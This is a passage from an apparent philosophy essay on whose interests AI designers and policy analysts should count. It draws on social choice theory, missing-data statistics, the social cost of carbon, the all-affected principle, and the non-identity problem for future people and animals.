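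The readings also need different defences, because zero weight is a judgement about whose welfare matters and assumed agreement is a factual claim about what absent people want. If that claim is true, a designer has a factual reason for asking only some people, so the practice has neutrality of justification.

AI researchers rely on this assumption more than they usually say. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating it. The paper says that designers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect. If that is infeasible, they should query a smaller group whose feedback leads to roughly the same result, perhaps chosen with methods governments use to select citizens' assemblies. The paper adds that small children and animals might need other people to represent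 them.

Conitzer and colleagues also note that RLHF methods assume there is a single true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some noise. If one such function described all of humanity, it would hardly matter which 40 contractors OpenAI hired, and hiring more would only reduce the noise. Conitzer and colleagues describe training on the pooled choices of people who disagree as an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences.

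### When can a designer ignore missing answers?

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The main condition has the confusing name "missing at random". It holds if, among people who are alike in everything the analyst has recorded, whether an answer is missing does not depend on what the answer would have been. (For some kinds of inference Rubin also required that the parameters governing who responds be separate from those governing the answers.)

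Rubin's condition allows some groups to respond more than others, as long as the analyst adjusts for it. Suppose half of the 100 people in the poll drive and half don't. Of the 50 drivers, 40 answer and 36 approve, which is 90%. Of the 50 non-drivers, 20 answer and six approve, which is 30%. Together these make up the original 42 approvals from 60 answers. If silent drivers resemble the drivers who answered, and silent non-drivers resemble the non-drivers who answered, true support is halfway between 90% and 30%, or 60%. The raw figure of 70% is too high because drivers were more likely to reply. The pollster can trust the raw figure only if silence is unrelated to people's views even before any adjustment, which is a stronger condition than Rubin's.

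Some non-users may meet Rubin's condition. If a company invites a random sample of the public and some people are on holiday that week, their absence probably tells us little about their views. But a company that draws only on its users' data has no answers from non-users, so it has nobody to reweight. It would have to assume that a user and a non-user of the same age in the same town want the same things. The differences that Zhou and colleagues found between regular and infrequent users are evidence against this assumption, so the company would need to ask some non-users.

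Future people are a harder case, because all of their answers are missing and we can't sample any. The assumption is still reasonable for some questions, since people born in 2150 will presumably want clean water as much as we do. It fails for questions about dividing something between present and future people, such as how fast to use up a mineral or how much carbon to emit. Living people get most of the benefits of emitting carbon now, and later people suffer much of the harm, so a person's date of birth affects both whether their answer is missing and what it would be.

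Animals rarely meet the condition on questions where their interests conflict with ours. For example, a pollster who assigns a hen the average person's opinion of cheap eggs is making an implausible guess about what the hen would prefer.

The problem in all these cases is that the reason a party is absent often also determines what it stands to gain or lose. In the example with 100 users, the users gain because they use the product, which is also why the company has their data. Assumed agreement is a good defence for leaving out someone who forgot to return a questionnaire, but a poor one for leaving out people whom a policy harms because they are outside the group that answered. A pollster could instead count every missing answer as a vote against change, which would give 42% here, but that is also an assumption about the 40 who didn't answer.

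### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

Economists have faced these questions for longer than AI developers, because a cost-benefit analyst has to decide whose gains and losses to add up. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, argued that their colleagues had paid too little attention to this decision. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. A thief, for example, gains from a burglary, and the analyst has to decide whether to count that gain.

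Whittington and MacRae distinguished several ways a party can have standing. It can take part in the decision, or have its preferences counted without taking part. If it can't express preferences, an analyst can count its welfare instead. Other people can also represent it, even though it did not choose them. A non-user could have standing in any of these ways, but for future people and animals the realistic options are an estimate of their welfare or a representative they did not choose. Whittington and MacRae thought that analysts could not always resolve problems of standing but should treat them more explicitly.

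The replies tried to find a firmer basis for the list. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle particular cases by going back to the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, held that standing is simply a question of rights, and that cost-benefit analysis rests partly on legal analysis. On this view, an analyst who leaves out a burglar's gains is following an earlier decision about property. This seems to describe much practice accurately, and it gives analysts a reason other than their own preference. But it moves the choice to lawmaking, where animals and future people also have no vote.

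Textbooks sometimes tell analysts to count effects "to whomsoever they accrue". Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, observes that in practice analysts must still decide whether foreigners count, which preferences count, and over what period. Analysts of climate policy face all three questions.

### Who counts in the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the long-term damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. It includes lower farm output, worse health, flooded property and changed energy bills. When a US agency proposed a rule that would cut emissions, it could multiply the tons avoided by this figure and add the result to the rule's benefits.

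Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Ohio does damage in Bangladesh too. An analyst can count damage to the whole world or only to the United States, which leaves out about 96% of humanity. Administrations have repeatedly switched between the two, usually changing the discount rate at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each change mattered. Two official reviews help separate the effects. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), by GAO, Congress's audit office, compares estimates from the Obama administration and Trump's first term at the same discount rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives figures at different discount rates while counting damage to the same population.

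| What changes | What stays the same | Estimate per metric ton |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the world, or to the US only (GAO) | 3% discount rate, emissions in 2020, 2018 dollars | $50 falls to $7 |
| Discount rate of 3%, or 7% (Congressional Research Service) | US damage only, 2019 power plant rule, 2016 dollars | $8 falls to $1 |
| Discount rate of 2.5%, or 1.5% (Congressional Research Service) | Damage to the world, emissions in 2030, 2020 dollars | $140 rises to $380 |

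Counting only Americans cuts the estimate to about a seventh, with the same economic models and discount rate. The full estimate stays seven to eight times the domestic one for emissions in every decade up to 2050. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the domestic estimate to about an eighth of its value at 3%. Together the two changes cut a $50 estimate to roughly $1, although rounding matters a good deal with figures this small.

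A domestic count gives foreigners a weight of exactly zero, so a flood in Bangladesh cannot affect the result, however many people it kills, unless it also harms Americans. Discounting gives future damage a weight that shrinks the further off the damage is but never reaches zero. At 7%, it takes roughly $870 of damage 100 years from now to equal $1 today, but a large enough catastrophe would still change the result. A discount rate also applies to a living person's old age as well as to the unborn, so it is not purely a weight on people.

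A domestic count need not ignore foreigners completely, just as a count of users need not ignore non-users. Damage abroad can reach Americans, and if the United States cuts its emissions, other countries may cut theirs in return, which helps Americans. Kingdon and Rennert, of the research institute Resources for the Future, object that the method behind the domestic figure ignored these spillovers and reciprocity. If they are right, $7 was too low even for somebody who cares only about Americans. The Congressional Research Service notes that others doubt other countries would fully reciprocate. Either way, under this argument, foreigners have effective weight only as far as their losses or responses affect Americans.

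US policy has since moved from counting fewer people to putting no price on the damage. The Biden administration had gone back to global figures, and in 2023 the Office of Management and Budget recommended them, along with a 2% discount rate for long-term effects. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to return to guidance from 2003, which favours domestic effects and default discount rates of 3% and 7%. That May, Jeffrey Clark, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). It told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and to look only at domestic effects unless they have to do otherwise. Clark wrote that even where courts require agencies to quantify emissions, agencies should not convert the effects into dollars. He expected cases that need a dollar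 figure to be "few to none".

In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and in September it announced the repeal of limits on coal and gas power plants (*EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants*, The Korea Times, 2026). The EPA estimated that the vehicle repeal would bring benefits of up to $1 trillion over 25 years, but it included no climate costs. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026, estimates a net cost of at least $700 billion through 2050 from repealing the standards for light vehicles alone. Carbon explains only part of the difference. The EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel savings, while Resources for the Future modelled the effects on drivers directly.

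Clark gives different reasons for the domestic limit and the missing dollar figure. The limit is meant to "prioritize the interests of the American people". This openly puts some people's interests first, so it has no neutrality of justification, though many people think a government is entitled to favor its own citizens. For leaving out dollar figures, Clark cites uncertainty about the climate, future growth, population, technology and discount rates. This reason doesn't depend on anyone mattering less. It applies to Americans too, since the EPA's sum includes their fuel bills but not the climate damage they suffer.

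When an analyst adds up dollars and leaves one effect blank, the total is the same as if that effect were worth nothing. The spread from $140 to $380 does show real uncertainty, and a precise figure could mislead people. The EPA argued that the temperature change from this one repeal was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future replies that small changes from many policies add up, and that analysts should include them and state the uncertainty. I think this is right. A pollster who doesn't know how 40 silent people would vote can report that support is between 42% and 82%, and has no good reason to report only one end of that range.

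## Should everyone affected by a decision have a say in it?

When a government counts only domestic damage from carbon, it leaves out most of the people whom the damage will reach. Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. On this view, the government should give those people a say as well as count the damage to them. The principle is probably the best general argument for including non-users, because it applies wherever they live and whether or not they bought the product.

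### The principle and the argument for it

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) places the maxim in private law, where it gave a say to guardians jointly responsible for a child but not to the child.

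The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle, but he saw that each decision could need its own electorate, since a city's school policy might affect one resident and its zoning another. He also saw that people who paid more tax might claim more of a say. A friend in Latin America had half-seriously suggested that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to his country, and Dahl told readers not to dismiss this as absurd.

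The Barsebäck nuclear plant is a real case of the same kind. Sweden built it on its south coast, and Arrhenius notes in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of it. Swedish voters controlled the plant's location, maintenance rules and closure through their parliament. Danes had hardly any influence, although they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

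The argument for the principle starts from the idea that votes are valuable because they let people protect their interests. If so, a Dane who lives near the plant needs a vote as much as a Swede does. The Dane has no vote because of the border, but the border wouldn't make an accident any less harmful. In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) argues that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, so the best way to protect those interests is to let the people themselves vote. Letting a community draw its own boundaries however it likes would also mean that nobody could have campaigned for votes for women or workers in the name of democracy, which Goodin finds absurd.

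A vote may not protect people very well, though. In Fung and Gray's edited volume, the political theorist Anna Stilz gives the example of Navajo people in the United States, who have votes but may not have enough of them to defend their interests. Secure legal rights might help them more. So even if everyone a decision affects has a claim to some protection, it takes a further argument to show that it should be a vote.

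### Goodin's circle

Working out who is affected also raises a logical problem, which Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) made well known. Who is affected can depend on the decision, and the decision can depend on who votes. Suppose a county must build an incinerator in either Upton or Norton, and each village wants it to go to the other. If the county builds it in Upton, the decision affects only Upton's residents, so only they should have voted. But they would have chosen Norton, which would have affected only Norton's residents. Then only Norton's residents should have voted, and they would have chosen Upton.

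The general form of the circle is as follows:

1. The people who should vote are the people whom the decision affects.
2. Whom it affects depends on what the voters decide.
3. What they decide depends on who votes.

The natural solution is to include everyone who would be affected under any of the options, so both villages would vote. Goodin goes much further, because the options themselves could have been different. The county could have considered a third village or spent the money on a school. Lagerspetz notes in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) that any dollar or hour used for one purpose could have gone to another, so almost everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

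Arrhenius thinks we can stop much earlier. On this account, people's stake in a decision is the difference between the options in front of the voters. If a group would be 10 units worse off under one policy than under the other, it has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins. We can therefore work out who is affected before anybody votes. This seems enough to break the circle, since it gives a vote only to Upton and Norton.

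It doesn't deal with the power to choose the options. A county that lists only Upton and Norton has already protected every other village, and a company that asks the public to choose between two versions of a chatbot has already decided to release one. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a middle course for states, in which they include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions they have the legal authority and capacity to take. If we applied the same test to companies, a local bus operator might have to include one town, and Google, because of its AI search summaries, a large part of humanity.

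Goodin doesn't think it matters if we include too many people because, if everyone votes purely on the basis of their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 voters but not a million others. Even if the million did vote by tossing coins, the gap between their two sides would typically be around 1,000 votes. About one time in six, their votes would overturn a unanimous vote by the 1,000 people affected.

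Lagerspetz points out that real voters also have prejudices and trivial preferences. If just 50.1% of the million opposed what the 1,000 wanted, the 1,000 would lose. Jennifer Rubenstein, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, argues that the principle therefore has an "exclusive face", under which people unaffected by a decision should have no influence over it. This is awkward for current AI practice, because the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers to customers' prompts had little personal stake in most of those answers, yet their rankings trained the model.

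### A say in proportion to the stake

A decision process can include many people without letting them outvote those with the most to lose, by giving people unequal influence. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". On this view, equal votes suit general elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal.

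Take the company whose policy would bring 100 users 1 unit each and cost 40 non-users 5 units each. If everyone votes according to their interests, the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users vote, one vote each | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| Everyone votes, one vote each | 100 | 40 | Passes |
| Everyone votes, one vote per unit at stake | 100 | 200 | Fails |

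Giving the non-users ordinary votes doesn't change the outcome, because there are fewer of them. They can stop the policy only if their votes reflect how much they would lose.

The third rule gives the same answer as adding up gains and losses, and this is no coincidence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem about it, which in its simplest form works as follows. Let $u_i(x)$ be how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests. When the choice is between $x$ and $y$, give each person a number of votes equal to the size of the difference, $|u_i(x)-u_i(y)|$. People who do better under $x$ add their votes to its side, and people who do better under $y$ subtract theirs. The lead of $x$ over $y$ is therefore

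$$\sum_i \big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big) = \sum_i u_i(x) - \sum_i u_i(y)$$

So $x$ wins exactly when its total is higher. Totals can't form a cycle, so this rule also avoids the deadlock that majority voting can produce between three drive modes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's full version adjusts the scale so that a gain to someone worse off counts for more.

In this proposal, a person's stake in a decision is its effect on their life, and strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to extra votes. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the idea that everyone affected should have a vote. In his example, four men propose to a woman, and her choice will greatly affect all of them, but the five shouldn't vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that her interest in such a decision is strong enough to give her a veto. The suitors can still have a weaker influence, such as a chance to make their case,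 which she is free to ignore.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to measure the stakes. Lagerspetz objects that the proposal assumes that people agree on what the issues are, which interests they affect, how strongly, and how to balance those interests fairly, although politics is largely a dispute about these matters. The proposal also has an unattractive precedent. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, people once had between one and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid. Defenders of such systems argued that those with more property had more at stake.

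Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend proportional votes against the charge that they would favour the rich. They deny that having more money at stake means having a stronger interest. In their view, a billionaire's investment can matter less than a site that a few poor people depend on for their traditional way of life. This view is reasonable, but it gives a lot of power to whoever measures the stakes. If an AI company measured them by how much people used its product, it would give non-users no votes and could still call the system proportional.

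Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have suggested giving everyone the same total voting power, which each person can divide among the decisions that affect them. A non-user could then use a large share of hers on decisions about the one AI system that screens her job applications. This relies less on an official's estimate of her stake, but someone badly affected by many decisions would have to spread the same voting power more thinly.

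### An ideal or a procedure?

If every decision affects a different group, every decision seems to need a different electorate. Frederick Whelan thought this made the principle unworkable, and he also argued that deciding who is affected would itself require an earlier vote. Arrhenius answers the charge of unworkability by separating democracy as an ideal, which is what we are aiming for, from democracy as a decision method, which is a practical way of getting closer to that ideal.

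Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, already rely on this distinction. Nobody can calculate how every act affects everyone's well-being, and people who tried would often get it wrong. Utilitarians therefore recommend rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, and judge those rules by how much well-being they produce. Similarly, we can use the all-affected principle to judge electoral systems without organising a separate electorate for each decision.

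Existing institutions partly meet this ideal. A town council handles local buses, and a parents' association gives parents a say in their children's school. Fung and Gray cite Dahl's count of 1,467 separate political bodies in the New York metropolitan region and his remark that the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. These overlapping bodies roughly match decisions to the people they affect, mostly by geography.

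Lagerspetz doubts that we can always tell which arrangement is closest to the ideal. Suppose a decision affects all of humanity, but a worldwide vote is impossible. It doesn't follow that a whole country should vote on it rather than a town, because whatever ruled out the worldwide vote might also count against the national one. This is a fair warning about comparing very different institutions, but many choices are easier. A car company that surveys a random sample of the people living along its routes comes closer to the ideal than one that learns only from passengers, and it can do so without consulting the whole world. The cost of a perfect survey may excuse running an imperfect one, but it isn't a reason to skip the survey altogether.

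### People who have to obey

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives the say to those bound by a decision-maker's rules. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to this idea when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) describes the political theorist Arash Abizadeh's version of the principle. He argues that coercion makes one person an instrument of another's will, so the state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces. In a democracy, that means letting them take part in making the rules. Someone whose house loses value because of a new road is worse off, but nobody has ordered her to do anything. Ludvig Beckman, who also defends the principle, adds that it avoids Goodin's circle because we can know before a vote which people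 live under a government's laws, even if we don't yet know which laws will pass.

A private company doesn't make laws for non-users. A neighbour who breathes a car's exhaust would therefore have a claim to vote on pollution law, but not to help choose the car's default speed. When a government uses an AI system, however, non-users can be subject to its decisions. For example, a tax office might use a model to decide who must pay a penalty, including people who have never used a chatbot. The case is less clear when a private employer's software rejects a job applicant, since the employer can refuse to hire her but can't command her.

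This principle comes closest to supporting counting only users' preferences, because a company's terms of service bind its users and not the public. But the support is weak, because Abizadeh's argument concerns people whom a state can force to obey, and a user who dislikes a chatbot's terms can usually stop using it.

The principle may also fail to keep the list short. Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce foreigners who might want to enter, so those foreigners should also have a say in the controls. Arrhenius observes that South African law binds people everywhere, in the sense that anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution. Beckman proposes a narrower test, under which people must have legal duties and be within reach of the institutions that enforce them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle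 has serious difficulties. They suggest treating subjection to law as one way of being affected, so that the all-subjected principle becomes part of the all-affected one.

### Limiting the harm instead of widening the vote

In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders (2012) rejects the idea that having interests entitles people to vote. He holds that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can take part. Some beings have interests without being agents, which matters especially for animals. But most non-users are adults who can act as well as anyone else, so requiring agency doesn't by itself exclude them.

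Saunders argues mainly that any group of people, like an individual, may run its own affairs as long as it doesn't harm others. Saunders thinks we should enforce that limit rather than give outsiders a vote, unless the harm is unavoidable.

The example of the 40 non-users shows the appeal of this view. If they had ordinary votes, they would be outnumbered 100 to 40 and suffer the same losses as before. A rule against harming them would protect them however few they were. On this view, a company may consult only its users, but it may not let them choose a policy that makes money or saves time by harming other people.

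However, many AI decisions impose some harm whatever the designer chooses. A faster car pollutes more, while a slower one may hold up the drivers behind it. A hiring model that rejects fewer good applicants may let through more bad ones, harming their future colleagues. In such cases Saunders's exception applies, and there is again a case for giving outsiders a say. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an injury, and it would be odd to leave that entirely to the people who benefit.

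### Keeping the state as the unit

Song's case for the state begins with the conditions democracy needs. Members must be political equals, which requires equal rights and a fair chance to use them. They also need enough solidarity to listen to one another and support policies that help people worse off than themselves. States can enforce equal rights, and their shared institutions give people some reason to trust each other. Representatives of a fixed territory also know whom they must answer to.

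Electorates that changed with every decision would lack most of this. Voters would have little time to inform themselves or build trust, and much of politics would become a dispute over who was entitled to vote. In a single worldwide electorate, each person would have very little influence. Song cites studies in which turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, although the main difference is between very small countries and all the others.

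This is a principled defence of existing boundaries, and Song says explicitly that it doesn't rest on the fact that they already exist. It can still produce bad results if nothing supplements it. Arrhenius imagines a US referendum on where to hold nuclear tests. Americans could choose Nevada, where the fallout would land on Americans, or a site by the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. If only US citizens count, a vote for the border site is fully democratic. Song doesn't go that far. She allows a state's boundaries to be adjusted to take account of who is affected or coerced, for example by letting long-term foreign residents vote, as long as citizens remain politically equal.

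On Song's view, non-users should have a say through national law more than through company consultations. A citizen who has never used AI has the same vote on AI regulation as someone who uses it every day. A non-user abroad would have to rely mainly on her own government. But the argument doesn't justify a company in listening only to its users, because they aren't the kind of group that Song thinks is worth protecting from outsiders. A chatbot's users are scattered across many countries, have no common institutions and don't owe each other equal political rights.

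### A say that is not a vote

According to Fung and Gray, most contributors to their volume apply the all-affected principle to companies, charities and other organisations as well as governments. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, for example, discuss the Gates Foundation's work in Botswana, where about $100 million for AIDS treatment and care helped to reduce deaths from the disease. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal deaths jumped. Some critics think better-paid AIDS jobs drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The people who used those other services had little chance to influence the foundation's plans. An AI company can also affect non-users indirectly, for example by helping some patients book appointments faster, which makes patients without the technology wait longer.

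Contributors disagree about how much the principle can justify. Goodin, Warren and Gray explore it as a foundation for democracy. Joseph Carens treats it more modestly as a warning sign, because an excluded person's complaint may really be about justice or human rights. Laura Valentini wants decision-makers to consider affected interests almost everywhere but denies that being affected is enough to earn a say. She lived in Britain as a foreigner during the Brexit referendum and thinks her contributions to the country's shared institutions entitled her to some influence. A non-user whose writing helped to train a model might make a similar claim, although someone whose text a company collected without asking did not really join a shared institution.

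Lagerspetz rejects the usual version of the principle but accepts that people significantly affected by a decision normally have a right to be heard. This could mean a right to information, consultation, complaint or appeal. Such a right would be valuable to the rejected job applicant, who probably cares more about having her application reconsidered than about casting one vote among millions on the software's design. It would also be much easier for a company to provide than a vote.

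There is a principled case for denying non-users a vote, but it rests on a contested theory of what democracy is for. If democracy is meant to protect people's interests, the Danes near Barsebäck had a strong complaint about having no vote. If it is meant to let people under the same laws govern themselves as equals, their complaint was mainly about safety. Others value democracy because it tends to reach correct answers, and Arrhenius notes that on this view we should include people according to how likely they are to be right. A designer can reasonably adopt one of these theories and exclude people on that basis, but the exclusion lacks neutrality of justification because the theory is disputed.

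## Can people not yet born and animals count as affected parties?

The all-affected principle clearly covers a neighbour who breathes a car's exhaust. It seems to cover a woman born in 2300 just as clearly if nuclear waste we bury today leaks into her drinking water, but the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that our decision about the waste does not affect her in the sense relevant to the principle. If he is right, leaving her out breaks no democratic rule. Animals raise a different difficulty, because a hen has something to lose but cannot take part in a decision.

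### Tännsjö's argument

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), starts from a problem for anyone who accepts the principle:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Our political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part in our decisions.

Together these claims mean that the principle cannot be satisfied. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, proposed including future people by reserving seats in parliament for their representatives. Tännsjö replies that these would not be representatives in the usual political sense, because future people could never hold them to account. He instead denies that our political decisions affect future people.

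He relies here on the non-identity problem, which Thomas Schwartz set out in 1979 and Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still describes it as one of the most challenging problems in population ethics. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change whom people meet and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. These differences spread with each generation. Parfit thought it plausible that if a community had chosen the other of two economic policies, none of the people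 living there three centuries later would have been born.

Tännsjö divides future people according to how their existence depends on a decision. Necessary people will exist whatever is decided. There are many of them in the near future, but he thinks there are hardly any after a couple of generations, and those few probably live somewhere too isolated for the decision to affect them. Actual people will be born because of the decision. A different decision would not have made their lives better or worse, because other people would have lived instead. Merely possible people would have been born only if the decision had been different, and nothing can happen to them because they never exist.

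The difficulty also arises in the formula that measures a person's stake in a choice between $x$ and $y$ as $|u(x)-u(y)|$. Suppose the woman in 2300 exists only because we chose $x$. She has no level of well-being in a world that doesn't contain her, so $u(y)$ is undefined for her. On Tännsjö's view, she therefore has no stake that could entitle her to a say.

People at conferences have repeatedly raised nuclear waste as an objection to Tännsjö. Suppose a government can bury its waste cheaply or safely, and the cheap method will leave people in 2300 with poor health but lives still worth living. The objectors say that those people, whoever they turn out to be, have an interest in safe burial. Tännsjö denies this, arguing that each of them should be glad the government chose the cheap method, because that person would otherwise never have been born. He also finds it hard to believe that they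 could share an interest as a group that none of them has individually.

Tännsjö nevertheless believes that burying the waste cheaply would be wrong. He is a utilitarian, so he can call an act wrong for lowering total well-being even if it wrongs nobody in particular. But he rejects the idea that we could discover this by adding up the interests of the people affected. For decisions about the distant future, he wants living people to use democracy to find the morally correct answer. Condorcet's jury theorem gives this some support: if voters are right more than half the time on average, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer.

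This concession greatly narrows Tännsjö's defence of the usual practice. Under his argument, a government may leave the woman in 2300 out of the vote, but the voters must still take her well-being into account when they ask what is right. A designer who simply adds up the preferences of current users never asks that question, so the argument does not justify this method.

The argument also doesn't cover many people who will be born soon. Most babies due next spring will be born however parliament votes this week. The vote can make them better or worse off, and they can't take part in it, so the original problem remains for them. Tännsjö relies on people's ordinary concern for their children and grandchildren, but that concern doesn't give those descendants a part in the decision. Sjöstedt (2023), in *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?*, suggests something closer to participation.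 A child born next spring will reach voting age while many of today's voters are still alive, and can then approve or reject what representatives did on her behalf. People born in 2300 can't do this. Sjöstedt would treat them like the citizens of another country, whose right to govern themselves we must not undermine.

Tännsjö allows an exception even for the distant future. Following the philosopher Alan Carter, he accepts that someone who hides a can of poisoned food harms the stranger who finds and eats it many generations later. He thinks such cases have little relevance to politics. But some official decisions look more like hiding the can than choosing an energy policy. For example, the choice between two seals for a waste vault may change hardly anyone's life until the seal fails. A defender of Tännsjö could reply that over three centuries, even a small change in a factory's schedule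 would alter who was born. But then hiding the can might also alter who was born, and Tännsjö's exception would no longer hold.

### Other ways to be affected

Tännsjö's argument assumes that a decision harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Partridge, in *The Future*, accepts that the argument from non-identity is valid but treats its conclusion as a reason to reject the principle behind it. A theory is probably wrong if it implies that we may ruin the planet for everyone born after 2300 as long as their lives remain barely worth living.

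One alternative measures harm against a threshold. Otten's *Strong External Representation of Future Generations* takes this idea from Lukas Meyer and Dominic Roser, who hold that we have a duty not to cause people to be "worse off than they ought to be". If a decent life requires clean water, the waste harms the woman in 2300, whether or not she would have existed without it. This is fairly close to how people ordinarily speak, though Tännsjö considers it fanciful. Suppose a girl's parents met while working at a factory, and its smoke later gives her asthma. She wouldn't exist without the factory, but most people would still say that opening it affected her.

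The threshold view is harder to defend when future people are above the threshold. In Parfit's Depletion case, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. If the later people still have decent lives, they have no complaint on this view, even though conservation would have given different people far better lives. Somebody also has to set the threshold, and a higher one gives future people more claims against us.

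Parfit proposed comparing the groups instead. On this approach, depletion is the worse choice because it is less good for the people who would exist under it than conservation is for the people who would exist under conservation, even if no one would live under both policies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers similarly think that a plausible view must judge outcomes at least partly apart from their effects on particular people.

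Another reply appeals to the interests that any future person would have. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, examines a version by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who builds on T. M. Scanlon's theory that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar argues that we can work out what people owe each other from their positions, such as employer and employee, without knowing who they are. Anyone living above leaking waste has reason to object to it, so on his view we wrong whoever ends up there.

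Martin thinks this fails as an interpretation of Scanlon. In Scanlon's theory, reasons belong to particular people, and the woman in 2300 has no reason of her own to reject the decision that led to her birth. Attributing the reason to "a future person" replaces her with an abstract description. But Martin allows that in a legal system it may be enough that someone fits a general description. A rule about whose interests to count in a vote or a cost-benefit study seems more like a law than a private moral judgement, so the objection is weaker here.

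Governments already plan for people they can't identify. A city can plan school places for 2035 without knowing which children will fill them. Rose (2019), in *Non-identity*, points out that in politics, even living citizens' interests are usually considered in general terms, without regard to each person's genes. Citing Clare Heyward's 2008 work on the conflict between the all-affected principle and non-identity, Setälä (2024) suggests in *The Politics of Non-Existence* that future generations have potential interests we should take into account, even though they have no actual interests yet.

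A simpler objection is that people who don't exist can't have rights. The reply is that they will have rights later, and we can do things now that will violate them. The poisoned can is an example, since the harm happens when somebody opens it.

Rose also objects that the argument from non-identity would justify whatever we do. Whether we deplete the planet or conserve it, the people who follow should be glad, though they would be different people in each case. So the argument doesn't help us choose between the two policies. Tännsjö would agree, which is why he wants a separate moral judgement.

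A rule based on Tännsjö's account has neutrality of treatment because it applies the same test to everyone, namely whether they would be better off under another option. But it lacks neutrality of justification, because that test relies on a contested view of what it means to affect somebody.

### Is adding people neutral?

A designer could accept that future people matter if they exist, and still claim that adding a person with a decent life makes the world neither better nor worse. Many people share this view, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. For example, analysts who study road safety usually count the drivers a new crash barrier will save, but not the children those drivers will go on to have.

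The intuition that we have no reason to create happy people doesn't extend to creating people with terrible lives. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a person called Zeke, who would live for 60 years in constant suffering, with no happiness. Pressing it would clearly be wrong, mainly because of what would happen to Zeke. So even someone who shares the intuition has to consider the welfare of some people who might be born.

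Broome argues that the intuition also fails for decent lives. Consider three worlds in which everyone alive today is equally well off:

- In world A, nobody is added.
- In world B, there is also Dora, whose welfare is 20.
- In world C, there is also Dora, whose welfare is 80.

If adding Dora to world A is exactly neutral, then worlds B and C, which both include her, are each as good as A and therefore as good as each other. But C is much better for Dora than B and no worse for anybody else, so C must be better than B, which is a contradiction. At most one level of welfare can therefore be exactly neutral, and adding someone above that level makes the world better.

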